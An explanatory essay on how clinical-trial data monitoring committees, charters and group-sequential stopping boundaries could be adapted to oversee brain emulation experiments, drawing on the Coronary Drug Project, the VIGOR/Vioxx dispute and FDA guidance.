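# Independent monitoring committees and stopping rules for brain emulation experiments

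## Brain emulation, and how clinical trials came to be monitored

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular nervous system as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse or a human, but researchers do run simplified models of a whole fly brain. If later and better models can suffer, running one would be something like an experiment on an animal or a person, and somebody would have to monitor it and decide when to stop.

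Many large clinical trials, which test treatments on volunteers, have an independent group that looks at the results as they come in, while the doctors running the trial and the company paying for it do not. This group is usually called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board. It can recommend stopping the trial, guided by limits that the planners wrote down before the first result arrived. How far the same arrangement could protect an emulated brain is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what an emulation is.

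### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", which people often use interchangeably. It follows a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs, though its internal workings may differ. An emulation gives the same outputs because its parts affect one another as the parts of the original do, down to whatever level of biological detail its builders have chosen.

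Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none.

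The difference also matters for welfare. A program can print the word "pain" for reasons that have nothing to do with pain. An emulated mouse that squeaks and pulls back its paw does so through something like the process that produces this behavior in a living mouse, which is at least a reason to treat the behavior as possible evidence of pain.

The strength of that reason depends on the level chosen, and nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the model might also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for several features, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, plasticity (the way connections change with experience) and neuromodulation (chemical signals, such as dopamine, that alter how whole circuits behave).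 A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the living brain is measured separately.

### How far the field has got

The largest piece of mouse brain for which researchers have a dense wiring map is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and makes up roughly 0.2% of the brain's volume. Recording activity is harder. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*.

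Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons would need about 0.1 petaflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second, which a single modern graphics processor can deliver. It would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what one such processor holds. If that is roughly right, data is the scarce resource, and once somebody has the data, ordinary laboratories may be able to run the emulation.

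Emulation of the fly is further along. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes the brain as a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons, with roughly 50 million connections taken from a real fly's wiring diagram. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks the total away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics engine. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly.

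Eon Systems openly acknowledges the gaps in its model. The team set by hand how strongly a given neuron's firing turns the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking. The visual system runs but hardly affects what the fly does, and learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The Decoder's headline, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, uses a stronger term than the model supports. By the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues (one of whom, Philip Shiu, also worked on the fly), the model does well on wiring and neuron count but badly on plasticity and neuromodulation.

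Researchers have since produced a better basis for emulating a fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model leaves out. The map doesn't show how the neurons behave, which researchers must work out before they can run an emulation. The Google researchers and their partners expect to finish a zebrafish map next and to map part of the mouse brain. They describe modelling the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, as out of reach.

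### Whether an emulation could suffer

Zanichelli and colleagues understandably leave ethics and consciousness out of their survey, since a list of neurons and connections doesn't show whether a system is conscious or suffering. Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and it suffers if it has experiences that feel bad.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) accepted that the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy: experimenters should assume that the emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. If a laboratory would not cut into a living mouse without pain relief, it should not run the emulated equivalent without some substitute for pain relief. Laboratories can follow this principle without knowing whether the emulated mouse feels anything.

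The assumption gets some support from functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Organisation includes the internal causal structure as well as the inputs and outputs, so the diary model would not meet the functionalist standard. An emulation copies the organisation that functionalists think matters. If they are right, a good enough emulation of a mouse has a mouse's experiences, including bad ones.

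The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks they are probably wrong. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Part of his argument is that brains may do more than carry out algorithms, which is all a digital computer does. An algorithm applies a finite set of rules to symbols, one step after another. Brains may also depend on continuously varying electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely through tissue, and exact timing (in an algorithm, only the order of the steps matters). A computer can approximate all of these, but Seth suspects that this may not produce consciousness, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest food.

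The positive part of Seth's argument starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals, including those from inside the body, to keep the organism alive. In Seth's account, staying alive ultimately depends on metabolism and on cells continually rebuilding themselves. If conscious experience grows out of these processes, then software without a metabolism lacks the basis for experience, however exactly it copies the firing of the neurons.

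The two sides disagree, then, about what an emulation can safely leave out. An emulator picks a level of detail and discards everything below it. Applied to emulation, Seth's view implies that feeling may depend on what is discarded. Johannes Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that the view is indispensable for a balanced science of machine consciousness, but that most of the properties Seth points to might not be unique to living things. If so, some machines could still be candidates for consciousness, though this wouldn't show that conventional digital computers are among them.

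Seth concedes that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether", and that possibility is enough for Sandberg's principle to apply. He also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like, and emulation aims to make them brain-like. If he is wrong, he expects new kinds of suffering on a mass scale, which people might fail to recognise. There are no reliable tests for consciousness outside humans and perhaps some other animals. Seth advises against building conscious machines at all, which is more cautious than building them under supervision.

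### The Coronary Drug Project and the Greenberg report

Doctors who test a new drug also don't know whether they are doing harm. In *Monitoring Committees*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman trace the use of committees to monitor trials back at least to the mid-1960s and the Coronary Drug Project.

The *sponsor* of a trial is the company, institution or agency that initiates it and takes responsibility for it. The US National Heart Institute sponsored this one. The *investigators*, the researchers who conduct the study, worked at 53 clinical sites. The *participants* were 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. Some took one of five drugs that alter the fats in the blood, while the *control group* took a placebo for comparison. The trial used *blinding*, which means that neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The *protocol* is a written plan that sets out such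 arrangements before the trial begins. It also names the *endpoint*, the outcome that will decide whether a treatment works, such as death or a second heart attack.

Despite blinding, the project's investigators still received outcome data as it accumulated until 1968, and people who see results partway through a trial may change what they do. *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets, 2002) describes the typical ways this happens. Investigators who see one treatment ahead may become reluctant to enrol patients or start to enrol a different sort of patient. A sponsor whose drug is failing on the main endpoint but doing well on a secondary one may be tempted to swap the two.

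Early results can also mislead. Ellenberg and colleagues describe a trial that began in December 1990 and compared two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, in 467 patients. At the first review, in August 1991, the disease had progressed in 19 patients on didanosine and 39 on zalcitabine, and 6 patients on didanosine and 12 on zalcitabine had died. The monitoring committee shared these figures only with a few staff at the funding agency and recommended continuing the trial. By September 1992, the disease had progressed in 157 patients on didanosine and 152 on zalcitabine, and 100 patients on didanosine and 88 on zalcitabine had died. Zalcitabine, which had looked much worse at first, now had a small advantage. Ellenberg and colleagues think the trial would most likely have collapsed in the desperate atmosphere of those years if everyone had seen the first figures.

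In the 1960s there was no settled way to run a study as large as the Coronary Drug Project, so the National Heart Institute sought advice from a group under Bernard Greenberg of the University of North Carolina. The Greenberg report came out in 1967 but was not formally published until 1988. It described a board of senior scientists who contribute no data to the study as "almost essential", and it recommended a mechanism for ending a study early. The passage that DeMets and colleagues quote gives three grounds for doing so: the data have answered the question sooner than expected, the study cannot achieve its aims, or advances elsewhere have made it superfluous. Harm to the participants is not listed by name. It hardly needs to be in a drug trial, where finding that the drug kills people answers the question, but an experiment about something else, such as learning, can harm its participants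 without the harm showing up in its endpoint.

In April 1968 the Coronary Drug Project's Policy Board, a group of outside scientists, recommended that the investigators stop receiving outcome data and that a Safety Monitoring Committee review the data instead. The new committee was not very independent by later standards. Most of its first members were staff of the institute and the data centre. The others were the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, the director of a laboratory that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. More outsiders joined later. The committee took its concerns to the Policy Board, which advised the institute.

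Almost all the institute's later multi-centre trials adopted some version of this. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington, the practice spread to government cancer trials in the late 1970s and early 1980s and became more common in industry trials after 1990.

### The mouse run

No brain emulation project is publicly known to have a data monitoring committee. In its account of the fly, Eon Systems mentions no committee or other welfare safeguard, though the company plans a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. Those priorities may be reasonable for a fly model without learning or hunger. But monitoring an emulation the way doctors monitor a trial remains a proposal by analogy, with no track record to examine, so any worked example has to be invented.

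Suppose a laboratory has an emulated mouse that is good enough to learn. To find out whether the mouse learns a maze, the laboratory plans a single run (one continuous execution of the emulation under a stated protocol) lasting 30 simulated days. Once every simulated hour, the software logs whether an agreed marker of distress appears. The marker is a measurable sign that the investigators accept as evidence of suffering, such as a pattern of activity that goes with pain in living mice. The full run yields 720 yes-or-no readings.

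Much of the vocabulary of clinical trials fits this mouse run. The run has a sponsor, investigators and a protocol, and its endpoint is performance in the maze. The distress readings correspond to the safety data that a committee would review. The mouse is the participant, although it did not consent, and the plan so far has no control group.

The timing of clinical trial monitoring carries over less well to brain emulation. On hardware that runs the mouse at ten times natural speed, thirty simulated days take only three days, and a committee that met on the second morning would already have 240 readings to review.

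## What a data monitoring committee is and how it works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, defines a data monitoring committee in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) as a group of people with relevant expertise who regularly review the accumulating data from one or more trials and recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop them. The sponsor sets up the committee, but it should be independent of the sponsor and of the people running the trial.

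ICH E6(R3), the current international standard for running trials on people, has nearly the same definition. ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, reproduces the wording in *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*. A sponsor "may" establish a committee to assess a trial's progress, its safety data and its most important measures of whether the treatment works. The word "may" means that a sponsor can usually choose to have no committee. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the main text took effect in July 2025. A second annex follows in January 2027.

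Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) confirms that the FDA's text was still a draft at the end of July 2026. The final version will replace guidance from March 2006. The committee's main job is the same in both versions, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding. Since 2006, sponsors have extended committees to smaller trials and to some early trials in serious diseases. Some also ask one committee to monitor a whole series of trials, which might suit a laboratory that expects to run the same emulation many times.

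### Who may see what

Several other groups oversee a trial, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by the data they may see. Suppose that 40 of a trial's 2,000 participants have had heart attacks. That total reveals little about the drug. If 30 of the 40 were taking the drug and 10 the placebo, the trial has half answered its own question. Figures split by treatment in this way are "unblinded", and the FDA counts them as unblinded even when the two groups appear only as A and B. The committee is generally the only oversight group that sees unblinded figures for both benefits and harms. The division of labour in the FDA's draft looks like this:

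| Group | Its job | What it may see during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Recommends continuing, changing or stopping | Benefits and harms, split by treatment |
| Ethics review board | Approves the trial beforehand and checks that its risks remain acceptable | Generally only figures that do not compare treatments |
| Steering committee | Guides the conduct of the trial; usually includes staff of the sponsor | Recruitment, dropouts and overall event rates, but never outcomes by treatment |
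| Endpoint adjudication committee | Judges whether a reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the protocol's definition | Data on reported events, without the treatment |
| Sponsor's safety team | Works out which harms the sponsor must report to the regulator | Harms, split by treatment where necessary, but no data on benefits |

The adjudicators do not know which treatment each patient received, because a doubtful chest pain might look more like a heart attack to someone who knows that the patient took the suspect drug. The monitoring committee knows the treatments, so the FDA advises against letting it adjudicate.

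*Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) reports the views of an expert panel that met in 2015, whose members had between them worked with the committees of hundreds of trials. Some people would show a committee only the data on harms, or label the groups A and B without saying which treatment each received. The panel thought these restrictions were counterproductive and could even endanger participants. More bleeding may be acceptable if a drug prevents strokes but not if it does nothing, so a committee needs data on both bleeding and strokes to judge whether the trial should continue.

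### One review, step by step

A review starts with a data cut, a date after which no new records enter the report. The adjudicators finish judging the events up to that date. An independent statistician, who works for neither the sponsor's trial team nor the committee, then combines the outcomes with the list of who received which treatment and writes the report. The report has an open part, which covers topics such as recruitment, dropouts and late data with all groups pooled, and a closed part, which compares the treatments. Fleming and colleagues have seen reports of a dozen tables and of several thousand pages, and recommend a report short enough to support a decision.

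The meeting also has open and closed sessions. In the open session, the committee can question the sponsor and the investigators about how the trial is going and what other studies have found. Only the members and the independent statistician attend the closed session, where they discuss the comparison. Many committees hold the open session first. Fleming and colleagues prefer to start with a closed session, partly because it makes clear that the committee controls its own meeting, and partly because members then know what to ask the investigators.

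Some charters require members to vote on a recommendation. The 2015 panel preferred discussion until members agree, and reported broad success with it when the chair is good at getting members to share their views. But voting leaves a record of dissent, which could be useful when members disagree about whether the subject can suffer.

Finally, the committee sends the sponsor a written recommendation. Usually this is one sentence advising that the trial continue as designed. Otherwise the committee may recommend a lower dose, a change in who can enrol, a temporary halt or an end to the trial. It should then explain why, sharing only the unblinded data the sponsor needs to decide, because the trial may continue. The sponsor makes the decision. The committee keeps separate minutes of the open and closed sessions, and the FDA may ask for them after the trial ends.

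### Members, conflicts of interest and the charter

The sponsor or the steering committee generally appoints the members. Most are doctors who know the disease and people who know how trials work. The FDA wants at least one member to be a biostatistician, who votes, unlike the independent statistician who writes the reports. For trials with unusually high risks, the FDA suggests adding an ethicist. Few members are trained before they serve. The figure was only 8% in an unpublished survey that Fleming and colleagues cite.

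A member has a financial conflict of interest if the trial's outcome could substantially affect their finances. The FDA's draft allows members to take payment for their committee work but advises against any other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. An intellectual conflict is harder to spot. Someone who has argued for years that a treatment works, or that it doesn't, may be unable to judge the data fairly, and the FDA says such people are usually unsuitable.

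The FDA acknowledges that too strict a test of independence would exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject. The sponsor normally pays even those members who have no other ties to it. Fleming and colleagues suggest that, in industry trials, academic investigators on the steering committee could recruit the monitoring committee's members, and the trial's data centre could pay them. That puts some distance between the members and the company, though the money still comes from the company.

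The charter, the committee's written rules, turns all this into procedure. At a minimum, the FDA recommends that it cover:

- who sits on the committee, who votes, and how conflicts of interest come to light
- how often the committee meets, who may attend each session, and how many members make a quorum
- which interim analyses the committee will receive, including any planned for safety
- who prepares the unblinded reports, who may read them, and how they stay confidential

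Every member should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first participant enrols. Advarra, which sells committee services, suggests adding procedures for urgent safety concerns and for cases where the sponsor disagrees with a recommendation. Fleming and colleagues worry that charters have become too long and legalistic, and that some limit the number of meetings or confine the committee to safety data. They want the charter to state principles and leave room for unexpected events. For a first emulated mouse, where nobody knows which problems will arise, that seems the better advice on procedure, but not on the stopping criteria themselves.

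### The VIGOR board

A well-known dispute over a committee's independence concerns VIGOR, a trial the drug company Merck ran to see whether its painkiller Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that heart attacks were about four times as common with Vioxx (0.4% versus 0.1%). VIGOR's five-member safety board saw the gap widen and let the trial run to its end.

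In June 2006 the US broadcaster NPR investigated the board. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, quotes its findings at length. The chairman, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided that the heart problems did not justify stopping the trial but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, the company proposed counting only the problems reported to it at least one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. Three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx were therefore missing from the published paper. Soon afterwards, while some patients were still taking their drugs, Weinblatt signed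 a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day.

Weinblatt replied that he had exercised independent medical judgment throughout and that the board had finished its work before he signed. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of similar drugs, gave Pharm Exec a different account of the cut-off, saying that the board chose the date itself. A review for which Merck paid about $21 million concluded that the company's management had "acted with integrity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

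It's hard to say whether a more independent board would have stopped the trial. Three experts whom NPR consulted thought in retrospect that the board should have stopped it based on the figures. The board responded that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. One of the experts, Curt Furberg, pointed to the lack of evidence that naproxen protects the heart, but VIGOR had no placebo group to settle the question. A later Merck trial did include a placebo group, and its board halted it after 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had suffered serious clotting events. Merck then withdrew the drug in September 2004.

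The Merck employee's presence was a clearer failing, whatever its effect, because a closed session is meant to exclude the sponsor. Alan Silman, a member of the VIGOR board, has since said that the board "probably didn't have all the information we needed". He has not sat on an industry-funded board again.

Still, having no board can be worse. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) examined how Merck handled deaths in its trials of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease. In one analysis, the risk of death on Vioxx was about three times the risk on placebo, but neither the FDA nor the public learned of this promptly. The figures Merck sent the FDA in July 2001 showed a much smaller difference, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. They apparently left out people who died more than 14 days after they stopped taking the drug. One of the trials, protocol 078, had no monitoring board. Psaty and Kronmal judged that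 a board would have had reason to stop it (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2008).

### A committee for the mouse run

A committee of five could probably cover what the mouse run needs. A scientist who studies pain in mice and a laboratory-animal vet would know what distress looks like in the living animal. A biostatistician would handle the 720 readings, which all come from one subject. A computational neuroscientist could recognise when an alarming pattern is a software fault, and the fifth member would be an ethicist.

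The members would also need to see more than a clinical committee does, because the marker of distress is unproven. They should be able to look at the neural activity behind it and at what the mouse was doing at the time. For hours when distress is in doubt, the laboratory could copy the adjudication committee and have two or three outside scientists judge recordings in shuffled order, without knowing the day or whether the mouse was in the maze.

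Keeping the results from the investigators is harder than in a drug trial. There is only one mouse, so even a running total of distressed hours is a result, and the open part of the report can cover only technical matters such as missing readings and hardware faults. An investigator who saw distress rising on day 12 might quietly make the maze easier, or decide that the marker was too sensitive. The investigators also operate the computer and could open the log themselves, so the software would have to encrypt the readings and send them straight to the independent statistician, who would hold the key. Fleming and colleagues already recommend that this statistician have access to all of a trial's data without asking the sponsor, a recommendation that VIGOR supports.

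Speed is another difficulty. The FDA doubts that a committee is practical when a trial is short, and at ten times natural speed the mouse run lasts three days. But the FDA's two suggestions for short trials would suit the mouse run. The first is to build in pauses, for instance before each increase in dose. The mouse run could pause after every five simulated days, or twelve real hours, until the committee had reviewed the 120 new readings. The second is to use an independent monitor, who can act faster than a committee. The monitor could be on call and watch the readings between pauses.

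Finding independent members may be the main obstacle. According to the page that introduces the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. The page also lists 41 outside expert contributors, from MIT, Berkeley, Harvard, Google and the Allen Institute, a brain research centre. If all of them count as part of the field, roughly one in twelve people in it worked on the survey. Almost any emulation expert will have collaborated with the laboratory running the experiment, be competing with it, or hope to work there.

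However, only one of the five seats needs an emulation expert. The vet, the pain scientist, the statistician and the ethicist can all come from outside the field. The emulation expert could declare any ties and sit without a vote, or advise the committee in open session only. Several laboratories could also share one standing committee and pay for it through a university or a research funder, so that no single laboratory could choose or dismiss the members. The FDA's draft describes a model for this, a committee that oversees a whole programme of related trials.

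Intellectual conflicts of interest would remain. A member who is sure that software can't feel will think the distress readings are meaningless, while one who is sure that it can may want to stop the experiment at the first reading. Strictly applying the FDA's advice against members with strong views would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about the question. A workable test might be whether candidates will apply Sandberg's principle whatever they believe, and treat the readings as they would treat the same signs in a living mouse.

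### Which runs need a committee

US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research without consent. For other studies, the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness, and considers the case for one stronger when experience is limited or participants are vulnerable. The mouse run involves limited experience and a vulnerable participant. If the mouse can feel, the run may also pose something like a risk of death or serious illness.

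A model of the worm's 300 or so neurons would need only a page in the laboratory's records explaining why nobody expects it to suffer, rather than five experts and a charter. The same goes for a fly model like the one from Eon Systems, which has no learning and no real hunger. A later fly model that had both, and that reacted to injury as living flies do, would justify an independent monitor who could call in a committee. An emulated mouse that can learn a maze should have a committee from the start, and so should any human emulation, which might also be able to tell the committee how it felt.

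Species is only a rough guide to the risk of suffering. A fragment of mouse cortex with no body may be less likely to suffer than a complete fly, and ten thousand runs of a fly model could cause more total suffering than one run of a mouse model.

People who build small models will object that any such scheme tends to spread, and this is a fair objection to using one rule for every model. A worm laboratory might start hundreds of runs in an afternoon. If each needed a charter, a statistician and a meeting, the oversight would cost more than the research and protect nobody, and a field of 500 people could not staff it. In medicine, all trials have some plan for monitoring safety but only some have a committee, and the European Medicines Agency's text of E6(R3) encourages a "risk-based and proportionate" approach. Emulation research could likewise match its oversight to how plausible it is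 that the model suffers and how bad the suffering would be.

The weak point of a graded scheme is that a laboratory eager to start has a reason to grade its own model as harmless. In medicine, the ethics review board provides a check, because the FDA expects it to ask whether a risky trial has a monitoring committee. An emulated mouse is neither a patient nor a living animal, so existing boards may well decide that it is outside their responsibility. Someone outside the laboratory would therefore have to read the one-page explanation and agree with it before the first run. For a worm, this review might take ten minutes.

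## Stopping boundaries and the statistics of repeated looks

In the HIV trial that Ellenberg and colleagues describe, one drug looked much worse than the other in August 1991 and slightly better a year later. The committee had to judge whether the early gap was due to chance, as a committee must at every review. To help, planners often set a stopping boundary, a limit fixed in advance that calls for stopping when the accumulating evidence crosses it. To set one, they need to measure how strong the evidence is and how much has arrived.

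### The test statistic and the information fraction

Suppose a trial tests a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. Half the participants take the drug, half take a placebo, and the trial ends after 200 heart attacks. The committee looks at the results after every 40. At the first look, 27 of the 40 heart attacks are in the placebo group and 13 in the drug group.

If the drug does nothing, each heart attack is equally likely to fall in either group, like the toss of a coin. Forty tosses rarely split evenly, and the typical gap between heads and tails is about the square root of the number of tosses, here 6.3. The gap in the trial is 14, which is 2.2 times as large. This number is the test statistic, Z: the observed difference divided by the difference that chance alone typically produces. With *p* heart attacks on placebo and *d* on the drug,

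Z = (*p* − *d*) / √(*p* + *d*).

Other outcomes, such as blood pressure, need other formulas, but Z means the same thing. If the drug does nothing, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers who test their results once, at the end, usually take a Z outside this range as evidence of an effect. When there is no effect, such a result is a false positive.

The information fraction, *t*, is the amount of information collected so far divided by the total the trial plans to collect. After 40 of 200 heart attacks, *t* is 0.2. In the mouse run, *t* would be the share of the 720 readings collected so far.

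### Why repeated looks mislead

The 5% false positive rate holds for a single test. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated what happens when researchers test accumulating data repeatedly and stop at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive rises to about 14% with five looks and about 19% with ten. Five tests on separate sets of data would raise it to 23%; five looks at accumulating data raise it less because they share most of their data. After a thousand looks the chance is above 50%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

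Doctors learned of this result slowly. In the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund credit a two-page note by McPherson, in the New England Journal of Medicine, with explaining it in terms that people without statistical training could follow. McPherson used the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment does nothing. A Z of 1.96 has a p-value of 5%. Researchers who plan ten looks can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look. McPherson also told researchers to write the number and timing of the looks into the protocol.

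*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates a false alarm with a simulated trial in which both treatments succeed 30% of the time. About 40% of the way through, one group has 45 successes among 143 people and the other has 29, a difference of 11 percentage points with a p-value of 4.2%. By the end the gap is still 16 people, but the groups are much larger, so the difference has shrunk to 4.5 points and is no longer significant.

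The HIV trial followed much the same pattern. The formula above gives a Z of about 2.6 for the difference in disease progression at the first review and about 0.3 a year later.

### Three boundaries

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence than 1.96 at some or all of the looks, so that the chance of a false positive anywhere in the trial stays at 5%. Designs that do this at a planned series of looks are called group-sequential. Three boundaries are in common use, and for five evenly spaced looks they are:

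- **Pocock:** Z must reach 2.41 at every look.
- **O'Brien-Fleming:** at look *k*, Z must reach 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which is very high at first and falls steadily.
- **Haybittle-Peto:** Z must reach 3 at each interim look, and the ordinary 1.96 at the last.

The constants 2.41 and 2.04 come from a numerical calculation that adds up the chances of a first crossing at each look and adjusts the limit until the total is 5%. The Haybittle-Peto limits are a rule of thumb. Crossing 3 by chance is so rare that the interim looks add only a little to the final 5%. Sources differ on the interim limit. DeMets and Lan (1994) give 3.5 in *Interim Analysis*, while Ciolino and colleagues use a p-value of 0.1%, a Z of about 3.3.

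The O'Brien-Fleming formula requires the same gap between the groups at every look, which in this trial is 29 heart attacks. A single test at the end would require a gap of 28. The formula therefore allows an early stop only if the drug is already about as far ahead as it would need to be at the end.

The table sets the three boundaries beside one invented set of results.

| Look | Information fraction | Heart attacks, placebo / drug | Z | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
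|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 27 / 13 | 2.21 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 51 / 29 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 75 / 45 | 2.74 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 100 / 60 | 3.16 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | not needed | – | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Someone testing naively at 1.96 would stop at the first look. Pocock's rule would stop the trial at the second, O'Brien-Fleming at the third and Haybittle-Peto at the fourth. Between the second look and the fourth, 49 more people on placebo and 31 more on the drug have heart attacks. If the drug really works, using Haybittle-Peto instead of Pocock therefore leads to roughly 18 additional heart attacks among the participants.

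The HIV trial shows the benefit of the stricter rules. Its first review came after 58 of the 309 progressions recorded by September 1992, so it was roughly comparable to the first of five looks. A Z of 2.6 at that look crosses Pocock's limit but neither of the others. A committee following Pocock would have had grounds to end the trial over a difference that later disappeared.

Pocock's rule also makes the last look harder to pass. A trial that ends with a Z of 2.2 fails under Pocock but succeeds under the other two, and planners who want to avoid this must enrol more people. With O'Brien-Fleming they need hardly any more. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) gives an example with four looks in which the maximum rises only from 50 to 51.1 subjects. According to Gluud and Thorlund, statisticians argued about the choice through the 1980s and 1990s before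 most of them favoured the conservative boundaries.

That preference suits trials in which the committee is looking for benefit. But *Balancing Evidentiary Value* is about animal experiments, and it scores designs by the evidence they yield relative to the number of animals used. Pocock scored around 2–14% better than a design without interim looks, and the other two around 0–8% better, so the paper recommends Pocock. The right boundary depends on the burden of collecting another week of data and who bears it, which matters even more when the committee is looking for harm.

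### Spending the error as information arrives

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients in the late 1970s and early 1980s, exposed a practical weakness in these boundaries. Its monitoring board planned seven reviews and used O'Brien-Fleming limits, partly because early patients are not always typical and early deaths are few. At the fifth review, Z came close to the limit. At the sixth, it was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early.

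Some statisticians later objected, as DeMets and Lan recount, that the board had not met the assumptions of its method. The limits assumed equal numbers of deaths between reviews, but the board scheduled its meetings by calendar date. The published limits also did not cover extra meetings the board might have wanted, such as one between the fifth and sixth reviews or one a month after the sixth.

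Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the 5% as a budget. Instead of fixing the looks, planners fix a spending function, α(*t*), which gives the share of the false-positive risk that the trial may have used up by information fraction *t*. It starts at zero and reaches 5% at the end. Two common choices closely imitate the older boundaries:

- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√*t*)
- Pocock type: α(*t*) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*)

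Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a Z from a trial with no real effect falls below *x*, ln is the natural logarithm, and *e* is about 2.718. Halfway through a trial, the first function has spent about 0.6 of the five percentage points and the second about 3.1.

At the first look, the statistician finds the limit that Z would cross by chance with probability α(*t*₁). The second limit is set so that the probability of crossing it by chance, without having crossed the first, is α(*t*₂) − α(*t*₁). Each later look works the same way. The calculation uses only the looks so far, so nobody has to know when the next one will be or how many there will be. If the first meeting is delayed from 20% of the information to 30%, the first limit under the O'Brien-Fleming-type function moves from 4.38 to 3.58.

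According to DeMets and Lan, scheduling extra looks when Z gets close to the limit has little effect on the false-positive rate with the two functions above, even if the committee more than doubles the frequency of its looks. However, someone who chose a poorly behaved function and tried hard to abuse it could double the rate.

The choice of function can determine whether a trial stops early. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from the brain after a stroke. The investigators chose a function that allowed the trial to stop quite early, and they ended enrolment after the first interim analysis, when 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up. The p-value was 0.4%, or a Z of about 2.9. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary with the same four looks would have required a Z of about 4, so the trial would have continued.

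### Checking after every reading

Spending functions still require the total amount of information to be fixed in advance. They also usually rely on Z following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few yes-or-no observations. Another family of methods avoids both requirements and allows a check after every observation.

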